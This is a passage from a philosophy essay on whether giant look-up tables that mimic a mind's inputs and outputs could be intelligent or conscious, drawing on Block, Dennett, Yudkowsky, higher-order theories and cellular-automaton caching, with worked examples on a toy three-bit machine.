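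Block's machine still gives a reason to doubt step 1 of the four-step argument, if "functional organisation" there means the pattern of inputs and outputs. Intelligence seems more closely tied than experience to what a system can do, so if intelligence takes more than the right pattern of inputs and outputs, experience probably does too. This reasoning has no force for someone who, like McDermott, thinks the table might be intelligent.

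### Block's critics

Block considers the objection that the intelligence of any artificial machine belongs to its makers, and replies that this depends on what they put in. If they supply general methods of learning and solving problems, what the machine then works out is its own achievement, just as our intelligence is ours however much our parents had to do with it. But if the table produces a clever pun, one of the programmers had already thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation.

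One objection to Block is that he gives "intelligent" a new meaning by looking inside the machine. He answers with a story about Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves in the game against the other. We think he is a genius until we learn his method, and then we change our minds about him without changing the meaning of any word. In a note, Block adds that copying is not why the machine is unintelligent. An identical machine created by a cosmic accident would copy nobody, but its processing would be just as elementary and it would be just as unintelligent.

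Block is not sure what he would say if human beings turned out to work by searching strings. Perhaps the word "intelligence" refers to whatever process goes on in human heads, in which case he would have to call his machine intelligent. But he compares the question to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" An atheist can admit what would follow without giving up atheism, and Block thinks the psychological evidence overwhelmingly shows that we don't search strings.

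The table's limits raise other objections. It could not comment on this morning's news, but Block replies that an intelligent person can be ignorant of current events, and that the programmers could model the table's replies on a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for twenty-five years. The table also has a fixed length, so a test of unpredictable duration would expose it. Block replies that people have limits too, since nobody could keep up a conversation for five hundred years. A critic can answer that our language mechanisms could in theory go on for ever, given unlimited memory and freedom from boredom and death. Block is happy to agree, because the critic is now appealing to what goes on inside us, which a behaviourist definition of intelligence must leave out.

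Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. On this view, the example supports a kind of behaviourism, and Wittgenstein was right that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

A behaviourist who takes this line has to find a flaw in the machine's conversation. Suppose the interrogator spends most of the hour teaching it a physical theory that the programmers have never heard of, then asks it to predict the result of a new experiment. A bright pupil could make the prediction, and so can the table if the programmers studied the lesson and worked out the answer when they reached that branch. They must do the same for every false theory that an interrogator could teach equally well, and forget each one before starting the next. This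 makes their job even harder to imagine, but if they do it properly, the conversation has no flaw.

Ben-Yami's diagnosis is even harder to apply to the tables in the four-step argument. Up to their limit, they give the same outputs as the original process, so any oddity in their conversation is also in the original's. Their behaviour differs only after the last row. But it would be strange to conclude that a machine lacked intelligence for the first sixty minutes because it had no reply in the sixty-first, since we don't conclude this about people who die in the sixty-first. A behaviourist can reply that the person would have gone on talking if she had lived, but the machine would also have gone on typing if its makers had given it a longer tape.

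### Larger than the universe

Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that a table for a human being would at least be finite. People often judge one another to be conscious within seconds, so 10^20 bits is a generous allowance for everything that two people, A and B, would exchange before A had enough evidence that B was conscious. For every possible history H of their conversation, the table lists B's next action, f_B(H). There are finitely many histories, so a computer program could in principle reproduce B's side of the conversation. Aaronson concludes that if something fundamental prevents computers from passing the Turing test, it has nothing to do with which functions are computable.

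But a finite table can still be enormous. Each extra bit of conversation doubles the number of possible histories, so there are 2^n histories of n bits. For 10^20 bits, that number has about 3 × 10^19 digits. Even much shorter conversations need tables that nobody could build.

| Estimate | What the table covers | Approximate number of entries |
|---|---|---|
| *GAZP vs. GLUT* | Twenty remarks of ten words each, using 850 words of Basic English | 7.6 × 10^585 |
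| Block | A hundred sentences, each one of 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words | 10^1,500 |
| McDermott | An hour's conversation, with about fifty messages from the interrogator | 10^17,500 |

McDermott tries hard to keep the number of entries down. If the interrogator can type 500 characters at a time, there are about 7.3 × 10^988 possible messages, nearly all of them gibberish. Limiting the interrogator to 10,000 common words, with a small allowance for names and punctuation, reduces this to roughly 3.3 × 10^367. The observable universe has a volume of only about 2 × 10^185 cubic Planck lengths, a unit far smaller than any known particle. Each further exchange multiplies the number of entries again, bringing the total to 10^17,500. (Exactly fifty exchanges would give more than 10^18,000, but the difference hardly matters at this scale.) Nearly all of the table consists of replies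 to things the interrogator never says. Recording which position the conversation has reached takes only a few kilobytes.

The bare table's size has little to do with how complicated the original is. At 265 inputs, the bare table for the three-bit machine has more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe (usually estimated at about 10^80), while the next-state table still has eight. The bare table grows so fast because it stores an answer for every history of inputs, whereas the original keeps a small state and updates it.

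The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks the table's size makes it irrelevant. He shares the intuition that something controlled by such a table would be an elaborate fake and not a person. But the table would be larger than the visible universe, and the device would have to search it at trillions of times the speed of light, so he does not regard it as a serious possibility. He thinks only a system that works out its replies on the spot, from the meaning of what it hears, could really keep up an unrestricted conversation. Copeland similarly argues that the table shows only that, in some possible world very different from ours, a machine could pass Turing's test without thinking. Turing never defined thinking, and to defend the test he needed to claim only that whatever passes it in the actual world thinks.

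Dennett also put a version of the objection to Block at a conference in 1978. He proposed to define intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly while avoiding an exponential explosion of search. Block replied that this concedes his main point, because it sets a condition on how the system arrives at its answers. He also thought the new definition might exclude humans, since our thinking may only postpone the explosion for long enough to be useful.

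Block's main defence is that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the behaviourist theory is about what intelligence is. He adds that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, so that all the tapes could fit into a space the size of a human head, and that programmers might find tricks to reduce the memory required. The suggestion about tricks doesn't help him much, because each trick would make the machine smaller by making it less like a bare table. McDermott imagines an interrogator who gives the name Pradeep and says that a question about it will follow. The full table needs a separate branch for every name the interrogator might give. A programmer could merge the branches by storing the name in a register and inserting it where necessary, but the machine would then be keeping track of a fact and using it.

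Whether it matters that nobody could build the table depends on the claim we are testing. The claim that having an experience simply is having a certain pattern of inputs and outputs has to be true in every possible case, so a machine that our physics rules out can still refute it. Chalmers's principle concerns only systems that obey the actual laws of nature, so a table that breaks those laws cannot be a counterexample to it. The same restriction applies to people who use tables to argue for the opposite conclusion. If no table could ever match a conscious process, then nothing in our universe is an example of step 4, and nobody can present that step as a discovery about which things have experience.

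The table's size is also a reason to distrust our first reactions to it. Nobody can picture 10^17,500 of anything. Most of us instead picture something like a filing cabinet, which seems obviously to feel nothing. It is safer to rely on features that large tables share with small ones. We can see by inspecting the 31-row table that no part of it holds the value of y, and adding rows would not give it such a part, even if the table became larger than the universe.

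### Tracing the answers back to their source

Almost all of the vast number of possible look-up tables contain gibberish. In *GAZP vs. GLUT*, Eliezer Yudkowsky asks how anyone came to have one that matches a person's behaviour. The abbreviations stand for "generalized anti-zombie principle" and "giant look-up table". In philosophy, a zombie is a being that behaves like a person but has no experience. Yudkowsky's principle is that if you trace talk about consciousness back to its causes, you will generally find consciousness among them.

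The obvious way to make a look-up table that controls a body is to take a computational description of a human brain and calculate its response to every possible series of inputs. The body looks like a counterexample because it could write papers about its inner life with nothing inside it except stored answers. Yudkowsky concludes that the papers come from a conscious computation, and that the table only transmits them, as a mobile phone transmits the words of the person at the other end. He adds that the calculation would create an unimaginable number of human beings, most of them driven mad by inputs unrelated to their actions.

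Block makes almost the same comparison, with a two-way radio, but notes that the person at the other end of a radio has to hear the questions to answer them, while the programmers have finished their work before the interrogator types anything.

McDermott tries to show that this difference is unimportant. Suppose an actor answers the interrogator in the character of Aunt Bertha. This is plainly cheating, because the interrogator is talking to a person. Now suppose a crowd replaces the actor. Each member records a reply to one possible next message, and the machine plays the recording that fits. The crowd then works two messages ahead, then three, until it has recorded the replies for a whole hour in advance. McDermott thinks every stage is still cheating, because the delay between recording a reply and playing it never becomes long enough to make the replies the machine's own.

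But a longer delay also means that the actors have heard less of the conversation. Actors who work three messages ahead have still heard the rest of it, while those who work a whole hour ahead have heard none, which is the difference Block pointed out. McDermott is more convincing when he claims that recording someone's thoughts does not make them the recorder's thoughts. Block would agree, since he credits the intelligence to the programmers.

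### A table filled by chance

We can separate the table from its history by supposing that the right entries came about by luck. Yudkowsky resists this at first. He argues that if someone made many tables at random and picked out the humanlike one, whatever picked it was probably conscious, and that if a philosopher stipulates that the right table turned up, the philosopher's own mind has selected it. But he still thinks a table that really did come about by pure chance would not be conscious, because there has to be more to consciousness than inputs and outputs.

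This answer rests on a separate premise, the denial of step 1 in its input-output version, and doesn't follow from where the table came from. Earlier in the essay, a functionalist character defends that denial by arguing that the table lacks working parts that form beliefs about beliefs or model the system itself (adding an observer would be one way to supply something of the kind). This argument is about how the table works, so it would apply equally to a table with any other history.

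Several commenters on the essay are unconvinced. One readily accepts that a table is conscious. Another argues that a large enough table can replace any process, so anyone who accepts conscious processes must accept conscious tables. That argument assumes that whatever preserves the outputs also preserves the experience, which is the point in dispute. A third commenter asks a more searching question, which is whether consciousness is supposed to depend on how a thing was made, even when the results are physically identical.

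Two such devices could be identical down to the last atom, even if one held answers that someone calculated from a brain and the other held the same answers by luck. They would respond in the same way to every input and every kind of interference. Philosophers disagree about whether meaning depends on history. McDermott mentions Donald Davidson's example of Swampman, an exact duplicate of Davidson formed by random processes in a swamp. Perhaps Swampman's words refer to nothing, since he has never encountered the things they would name. It is much harder to believe that he would feel nothing if he stubbed his toe. If experience depends only on a system's present condition and workings, then either both devices have it or neither does, and we cannot determine which from the origin of their answers.

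Yudkowsky can accept this, because he doesn't place consciousness in the calculated table either. He places it in the computation that filled the table, or in whoever chose that table from among the others. If his argument succeeds, it explains why humanlike talk about experience is good evidence of experience somewhere in the history of that talk, but it gives no independent reason to deny experience to the table. If the table was filled by pure chance, even that explanation no longer applies. McDermott notes that the same random process could produce a table containing a proof or a counterexample for every mathematical conjecture people care about, and its users would receive proofs that nobody had ever thought of.

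### Experience before the question

If the computation that fills the table is conscious, could its experience count as the system's experience when someone looks up an answer?

To fill in the three-bit machine's bare table, you could run the machine sixteen times, once for each sequence of four inputs, and write down the outputs. In the run with inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, y takes the values 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. When someone later gives the table those inputs, the device copies out the stored values of x, which are 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, and nothing takes the values of y. If the machine's process were conscious, the experience would have occurred during the run you used to fill in the table, even if you had then burnt the table, and it would not happen again each time someone looked up the row. A table that had the same entries by luck would work in the same way, although no run had ever taken place.

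Someone could fill in the table correctly without running the machine. The machine's rules imply that the output two ticks from now is the present output XOR the present input. After four inputs, the output is therefore 1 if exactly one of the first and third inputs was 1, and 0 otherwise. Anyone who notices this can fill in the last sixteen rows without calculating y. Nobody knows whether there is a comparable shortcut for a brain, but if there is, someone could make a perfect table without the original experience occurring. Yudkowsky allows for something similar when he imagines a future program that is not conscious but convincingly imitates human confusion about consciousness. He would trace its output to the person who wrote it to sound that way. But that person might not have had a headache while writing the program's complaints about one.

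McDermott fills the table another way, by mechanically rewriting a model of Aunt Bertha. He says that the model may have mental states but that the rewriting is mindless. Yet for every possible message, the rewriting program has to work out what the model would reply and what it would then believe. These look like the calculations that Yudkowsky says would create people. If doing them during a conversation gives the model mental states, doing them in advance would seem to do so too.

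One commenter on the essay suggests that experience might be scattered through space and time, an idea from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. Filling the table and looking up an answer would then be two parts of one long process, which does go through the right internal steps. This isn't obviously contradictory, but it doesn't support step 4, because the experience would belong to the whole process, of which the table is only one part. The process would also be connected to the world in a peculiar way. When someone pricks your finger at noon, the prick causes your pain. In the scattered process, the pain would have come from a simulated pinprick, perhaps years earlier. The process would also have included the pains of countless simulated injuries that never happened to the body. The real pinprick would determine only which row the device reads.

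## What a self-observing part adds to a table

An observer might supply the self-modelling that the functionalist character in Yudkowsky's essay finds missing from a table. Several theorists, writing about consciousness in general, think that a mental event becomes conscious only when some part of the system records, models or represents it. If they are right, adding an observer to a table that experiences nothing might produce a system that has experiences. But they disagree about what the observer has to do and whether it needs a real mental event to observe.

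### Drescher's camcorder

In Drescher's model, the Cartesian Camcorder makes what Open Philanthropy's notes call "smart" recordings, rather than copies of raw sense data. If you hit your knee on a desk, the recording would describe the event in concepts you already have and include how you, the knee and the desk are related. Other parts of the system can replay it at once or much later. Watching a replay is also a mental event, so the camcorder can record that too, and you can then be conscious of having been conscious of the pain.

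The model also explains why thoughts and sensations seem conscious in themselves, although Drescher thinks they are unconscious when they first occur. To check whether a mental event is conscious, you have to replay the recording of it, and the replay makes you conscious of it. Similarly, a fridge light would seem to be always on if you could check it only by opening the door.

Drescher's other proposal is about qualia. In the programming language Lisp, a gensym is a symbol with no parts or properties that the program can detect. The program can test whether two gensyms are the same, but may be unable to learn anything else about them. Drescher suggests that sensations reach the camcorder in a similar form. It would receive the information that red differs from green, but not how the visual system tells them apart. This would explain why it is hard to put the look of red into words. Drescher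 attributes this difficulty to a lack of access, since a scientist who examined your neurons could learn details that you can't, whereas philosophers often connect it with the privileged access each of us has to our own mind. The symbols might carry a little more information, such as how far apart two colours are, which could be why orange seems closer to red than to blue.

This sounds promising for the observed table, because if the camcorder receives only bare symbols, a table could supply the same ones in the same order. Drescher, however, thought that pure situation-action systems probably have no phenomenal consciousness. In the 2016 conversation, he distinguished these systems, which have a ready-made response to each situation, from prediction-value systems, which represent the likely effects of different actions and choose the one with the highest expected value. A thermostat is a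 situation-action system, and perhaps an insect is too. A bare table is an extreme case in which each "situation" is a whole history of inputs. Yet Drescher agreed with Muehlhauser that added algorithms could in principle make such processes conscious, as our own are when we sneeze.

These two opinions are compatible, because a situation-action system with the right observer is no longer a pure one. But the sneeze also suggests a limit to what the observer contributes. When you sneeze, you experience a reflex, which doesn't feel like weighing reasons for and against sneezing. Suppose that a table replaces the process by which someone chooses a chess move, and that an observer makes the system conscious of what the table does. By analogy, the system would experience a move coming to it, without the experience of considering and rejecting other moves. An observer could therefore give a table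 some experience without giving it the experience of the process the table replaced. A builder could make the observer report deliberation anyway, but the report would be false, and whether the experience of deliberating could accompany it is a further question.

It is also unclear how small the addition could be. Drescher called his intuitions pre-theoretical, and worried that neuroscience and artificial intelligence were not yet advanced enough to support a convincing model. He thought that experience requires at least the kind of modelling system that could form part of a prediction-value system. A device that only compares two bits has no such system. An observer that met Drescher's condition and made smart recordings would need concepts, memories and a model of its surroundings. These make up a good part of a mind, so the table would have replaced only the rest.

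### Models of oneself

In *A Computational Theory of Consciousness*, a book chapter that predates his paper on tables, McDermott reaches a similar view by imagining robots. One robot sees a stick bend as it enters a pool, feels the stick, and concludes that it was straight all along. To report that the stick *appeared* bent, the robot has to treat the output of its visual system as information about that system as well as about the stick. McDermott calls this introspective access. He then imagines a robot that can judge which colours are alike, as we can, but whose language system can use nothing else from its colour vision. If someone asks how it knows that a house is green, it can answer only that the house looks like other green things. The robot can't analyse this likeness any further, and the likeness plays the role for it that a quale plays for us.

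McDermott's bolder claim is that nothing more is needed for real experience. On his theory, a sensation is a perceptual event as the system's model of itself represents it. An ordinary thermostat reacts to heat without being conscious of it, but one that modelled itself as having sensations would be conscious. It would still not be conscious of any measurement that failed to reach the model. The philosopher William Lycan also connects consciousness with inner monitoring, but he thinks monitoring can only make someone aware of a quale that was already there. McDermott emphatically disagrees and holds that self-modelling alone creates the quale. If Lycan is right and a bare table has no qualia, an observer would find none. For McDermott, the table's lack of qualia is no obstacle, because he thinks ordinary computation has none either.

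However, McDermott's self-model affects what a system does. He means a model that the system uses to predict its own behaviour. He describes a robot standing next to a bomb with a lit fuse. Its model predicts that it will be destroyed unless it moves, and the prediction causes it to roll away. In an observed table, the stored answers already determine every output, so the observer can't affect anything except its own reports. This difference doesn't show in the toy machine because x and y never depended on m. In a system like McDermott's robot, the observer helps to guide behaviour, and replacing everything else with a table would end that influence. A builder could restore it by including the observer's reports in the keys, so that they help to select the next row.

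McDermott also warns against treating the self-model as the part that has the experiences, like a spectator in what Dennett calls the Cartesian theatre. A cell is alive although none of its parts is alive, and McDermott thinks experience belongs to the whole brain in the same way. With an observed table, most of the whole has changed, so he couldn't argue that it keeps the original experience simply because its observer is the same as before.

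Perlis sets a stricter condition in *Consciousness as Self-Function*. He imagines a robot called Ralph that needs a new arm within 24 hours. Ralph has to plan how to get one without spending too long planning, so he must keep track of the time. Keeping track also takes time, and giving each monitor its own monitor would lead to an infinite regress. Perlis concludes that Ralph has to reason about himself as one system, and that this reasoning must take account of itself. He calls this strong self-reference. A system achieves it through an action if it models its performance of the action, the modelling is part of that performance, and the model represents this fact. Perlis thinks the result is what he calls the ur-quale, a bare sense of "here I am" that would remain if you took away every colour, pain and particular thought.

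The observer in the toy machine doesn't come close, because m depends on x and y and represents nothing about itself. Making m depend on its own previous value would add a loop to the wiring but not a model of that loop. Perlis remarks that people have built many introspective machines and that none of them is conscious. He admits that his three conditions are rough, and as far as he knew nobody had tried to build a machine that met them, so we can't use them to work out how large an observer would have to be. Drescher's camcorder might come closer, since it can record its own replays. Perlis allows that the self you refer to may be your self of a moment ago, so a fast enough series of such recordings might qualify.

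### What the observer reads

In the original toy machine, the observer reads x and y. If a table replaces them, whoever builds the observed table has to connect the observer to something else.

The self-observing part can read the answers that the device looks up, as in the observed table described earlier. Because next x = y, comparing two successive outputs gives the same result as comparing x with y. The observer therefore gives every correct report, even though no working part of the table holds x or y.

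This depends on a lucky feature of the machine. Suppose the output were always 0 while x, y and m went on as before. In the example run, the correct reports would still be 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, but the outputs would repeat at every tick, so an observer that compared them would report 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. It could do better by also reading the keys, because each key contains all the inputs so far. Starting from x = 0 and y = 1, it could apply the original rules to those inputs and work out every later value. But then the observer would be running the original process, so the table would not have replaced it.

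Alternatively, each row could store copies of x and y for the observer to read. In the toy machine, the output column already lists the values of x, so the 31-row table needs only one more column. After the inputs 1, 0, the row would give 1 for both x and y, and the observer would report 1 at the next tick. This would work even if the output were always 0, as long as the table had a separate column for x. But in Drescher's model the camcorder records a mental event after it occurs, whereas these copies exist before the device is switched on, and the run need not include any event of the kind they describe.

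The builder could also keep live registers for x and y, and use a next-state table to update them. The original circuit for m could then stay connected to the same two registers. The device would differ from the original only in looking up x XOR u instead of calculating it. The case for saying that the experience is unchanged is strongest here, but the device is no longer a list of stored outputs with an observer attached.

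| What the observer reads | Reports in the example run | Reports if the output is always 0 | What else depends on the values it reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive answers | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Nothing inside the system |
| Stored copies of x and y | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 | Nothing inside the system |
| Live registers | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 | The next values of x and y |

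For the toy machine as it stands, all three arrangements are boundary equivalent to the self-observing process as long as the rows last, which is enough for step 2 on its weaker reading. Even their reports about their own inner states agree, but this doesn't mean the systems are alike inside. For example, the observer that compares answers always reports correctly, but the bits it compares have nothing to do with how the table arrives at its next answer.

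At every tick after the start, the bit in the observer's store and the table's output match the previous values of x and y. At time 4 in the example run, the store holds 1 and the output is 0, which were the values of x and y at time 3. A defender of step 2 might argue that if a mind can exist in different materials, these two bits should count as x and y in a different form. But they have only part of the original role. In the self-observing process, x and y help to produce their own next values, whereas each new output of the observed table comes from another search of the list. Changing the bit in the observer's store would therefore alter only a report.

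### An observer with no mental state to observe

Philosophers have argued about a similar case in connection with higher-order theories of consciousness, which hold that a mental state is conscious when the person represents herself as being in it. *Higher-order theories of consciousness* (Weisberg and Rosenthal, 2025) starts from the observation that we wouldn't call a pain conscious if the person was wholly unaware of being in pain. This idea is called the transitivity principle. The awareness has to seem direct. If you learn that you are jealous only because a friend tells you, your jealousy may remain unconscious. On Rosenthal's version of the theory, the awareness is a thought, such as "I am seeing red", about a separate first-order state, such as a visual sensation. The thought itself is usually unconscious, because making it conscious would take another thought.

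Suppose first that the observer in an observed table represents the look-up as a look-up. Higher-order theorists already have to explain why being aware of a rock doesn't make the rock conscious, and why thinking "I am metabolising bilirubin" doesn't make a state of your liver conscious. Weisberg and Rosenthal answer that nobody can represent herself as being in a rock's state, and that states of the liver probably can't trigger the right kind of spontaneous awareness in us. But the builder of an observed table can connect the observer so that each look-up does trigger a report from the observer. To deny that the look-up becomes conscious, a higher-order theorist would have to argue separately that finding a row is not a mental state, which seems plausible.

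Suppose instead that the observer represents the system as being in the states of the original process. It produces the equivalent of "I am seeing red", while the device beneath it only searches a list. Weisberg and Rosenthal discuss a similar case in humans, where someone who has the higher-order thought "I am seeing red" might be seeing red, seeing green, or in no visual state at all. The observed table resembles the last case, in which the thought has no target.

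Some higher-order theorists reply that this could never happen, because the higher-order thought wouldn't form without signals from the first-order state. That may be true of brains, but it doesn't rule out the possibility for an observed table, whose builder has arranged for the observer to receive whatever signals it needs.

Rosenthal (2018), in *Misrepresentation and Mental appearance*, holds that the missing target makes no difference to what the experience is like, because the higher-order state alone determines that. The first-order state contributes only by helping to cause the higher-order one, though a sensation can have other effects, such as changing how quickly someone responds to the next stimulus. If this is right, and the observer has the same higher-order states as before, the observed table has the same experience as the original process. The chess player could still have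 a sense of deliberating even though no deliberation takes place.

Block thinks this answer makes the theory incoherent. He is objecting to what he calls ambitious higher-order theories. According to *Phenomenally HOT*, a blog post about a seminar Block taught with David Carmel, an ambitious theory is meant to account for phenomenal consciousness, while a modest one is meant to account only for a separate kind of consciousness. A modest theorist can say that sensations have their felt character whether or not anyone is aware of them. On that view, an observer would give a table no experience that it didn't already have. An ambitious theorist says that a state becomes phenomenally conscious when we are aware of being in it. Block objects that if there is no first-order state, there is nothing to become conscious. If an experience occurs anyway, the conscious state seems to be the higher-order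 one, which contradicts the transitivity principle because the person is not aware of being in that state.

Rosenthal replies that we can be aware of things that don't exist, as Macbeth is aware of a dagger. On his view, the person in the empty case is aware of a sensation of red, and for a state to be conscious is just for the person to be aware of it in this way. Block calls this an abuse of the phrase "what it's like", and Weisberg (2011) accepts the charge. In *Consciousness is Not a Property of States*, Berger gives a different answer, in response to Jonah Wilberg's argument that there is no consciousness in these cases because there is no state to have it. Berger replies that individuals are conscious, not their states, so the lack of a state doesn't matter. Wilberg's view implies that the observed table has no experience, while Berger's implies that the whole system could have one.

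Richard Brown accepts part of Block's objection and builds on it. In *The Emperor's New Phenomenology*, Lau and Brown explain his proposal that the experience is the higher-order state. First-order states are then never phenomenally conscious, even in ordinary perception, so it isn't puzzling that an experience can occur when one is missing. Weisberg and Rosenthal object that, on this view, there is nothing it is like to be in pain, only something it is like to represent oneself as being in pain. They suspect that the dispute is partly about words. Brown and Rosenthal still agree that an experience can occur without its usual target.

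Whether such cases occur is partly an empirical question. Rosenthal cites "dental fear", in which patients under effective anaesthesia believe they are in pain when the dentist starts drilling. When they learn that the sensation is probably vibration combined with fear, they experience it that way from then on, but still remember the earlier sensation as pain. They seem to have been misdescribing a state, because the vibration and the fear are both real. Lau and Brown look for cases closer to the empty one, and discuss a rare form of Charles Bonnet syndrome in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex have vivid hallucinations of faces and objects. The patients are otherwise mentally intact, and it would be strange to insist that they only think they are having visual experiences. But Lau and Brown acknowledge that none of them had lost the whole visual cortex, so some first-order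 activity may have remained. The observed table goes much further by removing the entire process beneath the observer.

Lau and Brown also consider a compromise called joint determination. On this view, an experience depends on both a higher-order state, with a content such as "I am vividly perceiving whatever F represents", and F, a first-order state that supplies the details. They compare this to how an object's acceleration depends on both its mass and the force applied to it. If F is missing, the person has a sense of seeing something, but nothing in particular. They think seeing colour at the edge of your vision may be rather like this. An observer that refers to first-order states that don't exist would therefore have a vague experience, much poorer than the original. Whether stored copies of x and y could supply the missing details depends on whether an entry in a list can count as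 a perceptual state, and the answer doesn't follow from joint determination alone.

Rosenthal's theory is more favorable to the observed table, but only if the observer really has the original higher-order states, which is not obvious. In the observed table that compares answers, a report of 1 occurs because an output repeated, not because x and y agreed. If what a state represents depends on what normally causes it, an observer that has always worked this way correctly represents repeated outputs and does not represent x and y at all, even wrongly. There would be a better case that the old meanings persisted if the observer had worked normally for years before the process beneath it was replaced. The same problem arises with "I am seeing red". A part that produces those words, or the signal that used to lead to them, might not be having that thought.

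Even if the observer has the right thoughts, Rosenthal's theory supports step 4 awkwardly. The observed table would share the original's experience because the observer had kept the same higher-order states. Any device that caused those states would do as well, so it would hardly matter whether the table was functionally equivalent to the process it replaced. The theory also gives us no reason to expect the experience to continue if someone stored the reports as well and removed the observer, because the experience would depend entirely on the observer's higher-order states.

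## Replacing a running process by ever larger tables

Step 3 of the argument moves from the observed table to the extended table. If functional equivalence means boundary equivalence, this step needs no further argument. Someone who thinks experience depends on more than inputs and outputs needs another reason to accept it. One possible reason is that engineers can turn a calculation into a look-up a little at a time, and no single change seems big enough to end anyone's experience.

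### A cache that keeps growing

This argument comes from the 1999 exchange about Moravec's table of conversations, which took place on a mailing list called the Everything List. Hal signed with only his first name, but he was almost certainly Hal Finney, who argued with Corbin about look-up tables on another list in 2001. Hal credited the idea to Moravec's book *Mind Children*.

The argument starts from caching, a common way to speed up a program by storing results it has already worked out. Hal's example is a cellular automaton, a kind of grid that includes the Game of Life. One can build a working computer in some of these grids. A program that simulates the grid can check its cache for a patch of cells before calculating what the patch will do. If the patch is there, the program copies the stored result and may skip many steps. Otherwise it does the calculation and may add the result to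 the cache.

Suppose a conscious program is running on the grid. Few people would expect a small cache to affect its experience. But the patches could get larger and the jumps longer until a single look-up replaced the whole calculation. Hal wrote that anyone who thinks the original is conscious and the final table is not has to say at what point consciousness disappears, and whether gradually or suddenly.

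Programmers use caches like this in practice. *Exploiting Regularities in Large Cellular Spaces* (Gosper, 1984) describes one for the Game of Life, where a cell with two live neighbours out of eight stays as it is, a cell with three turns on, and any other cell turns off. Since only immediate neighbours matter, a four-by-four block of cells determines its central four cells one tick later, and an eight-by-eight block determines its central four-by-four block two ticks later. In general, a block 2^n cells wide determines a central square half as wide after 2^(n−2) ticks. The program can't jump further ahead, because by then something outside the block might have affected the central square.

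A four-by-four block has 65,536 possible configurations and an eight-by-eight block has about 1.8 × 10^19, so listing them all in advance soon becomes hopeless. Gosper's program stores each result the first time the program needs it, then reuses it whenever the same block appears, at any place or time. Gosper tried the program on a pattern that travels across the grid leaving a trail of debris. After an initial explosion died down, the speed of the simulation doubled every two or three minutes.

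Gosper remarks that in this program "configurations do not actually evolve". Different parts of the grid reach different times, and anyone watching the program run might see a moving pattern vanish and then reappear in several places at once. If a person were a pattern on the grid, many of her momentary states would never exist anywhere in the computer. Moravec (1998), in *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, thinks that doing a simulation's steps in a scrambled order would make no difference to the people inside it, and that only outside observers would notice. But this program also leaves steps out, which is different from doing them all in an odd order.

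A blog post, *HashLife and Permutation City* (2016), applies the idea to computer copies of human minds. An engineer starts by replacing the early stages of vision with equivalent algorithms, then replaces larger and larger parts until one box does everything. The simplest such box is a table. Ten times a second, the box combines a number for all the sense inputs with a number for the person's memory and looks up a row that gives the muscle signals and a new number for the memory. In a city of such people, engineers under pressure to save money would also put predictable conversations into the table, until the computer no longer calculated anyone's daily life. The post ends with the question of whether the inhabitants would still be conscious.

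The single-person box in this story carries its memory forward from one look-up to the next, so it is a next-state table whose state is one enormous number, rather than a bare table. A series of small changes can hide differences like this.

### The stages on the three-bit machine

Without its observer, the toy machine has two registers, x and y. The smallest change gives each register its own table. The table for x needs two rows, because the next value of x depends only on y. The table for y needs four rows, one for each combination of x and the input u. A single next-state table for both registers needs eight rows, one for each combination of x, y and u.

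A table can also jump n ticks at once. It needs a row for each combination of the four starting states and the possible series of n inputs, or 4 × 2^n rows. A table that jumps four ticks has a single row for the whole example run (x = 0, y = 1, inputs 1, 0, 1, 1), and that row sets both registers to 0. The original's intermediate states never occur, although the row could list the outputs that would have gone with them.

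| Device | Rows | Values of x and y during the example run |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tables for x and y | 2 + 4 | 01, 11, 11, 10, 00 |
| One next-state table | 8 | 01, 11, 11, 10, 00 |
| Table that jumps two ticks | 16 | 01, 11, 00 |
| Table that jumps four ticks | 64 | 01, 00 |
| Bare table for up to four inputs | 31 | None, because it has no registers |

A machine that interacts with the world has to wait for its inputs, so long jumps can make its outputs late. This problem doesn't arise in Hal's example, because a grid with nothing outside it receives no inputs, and a program can jump as far ahead as its tables allow. The toy machine can jump two ticks because the two outputs due in the meantime are the present values of x and y, which are already in the registers. But the output after that depends on the input arriving now, and a device that waited for all four inputs before looking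 anything up would produce it too late. Gosper's limit on the length of jumps exists for a similar reason.

To respond on time, the device also needs a row for every shorter series of inputs. That takes 4 × 31 = 124 rows, or 31 if the machine always starts in the same state, and these 31 rows make up the bare table. The bare table differs from a longer jump because it looks up the whole input history again at each input, while a jump puts a new state into the registers and the device continues from there.

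### Connections that merging removes

In *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, Hoel (2026) proposes designing AI systems to be as poor candidates for consciousness as possible, partly by making them more like look-up tables. Hoel warns in a footnote that replacing parts of a system with separate, connected tables is not equivalent to "flattening" the system into one big table. Hoel adds that partial replacement may still reduce the number of theories of consciousness that could apply, depending on how much of the system the tables replace.

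Flattening the toy machine removes a constraint that its wiring imposed. When x has its own table, that table receives only y, so no way of filling in its two rows can make next x depend on the input. There are 4 ways to fill in those rows and 16 ways to fill in the four rows for y, so the pair of tables can hold 64 different rules. The merged eight-row table can hold 65,536. Its maker has filled it in so that next x always equals y, but the wiring would now allow next x to depend on the input. Changing one entry in the separate table for x makes next x wrong in half of all cases, while changing one entry for x in the merged table makes it wrong in one case out of eight.

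The merged table still leaves x and y in separate registers, and flipping x still changes next y as it should. Chalmers describes a similar change to his population of tiny people, who gradually double up on their tasks until one of them does all the work. They leave written records of the state of each component, and Chalmers thinks that the system's experience survives as long as these records preserve its causal organisation. By this standard, merging the workers preserves the experience if the records stay separate.

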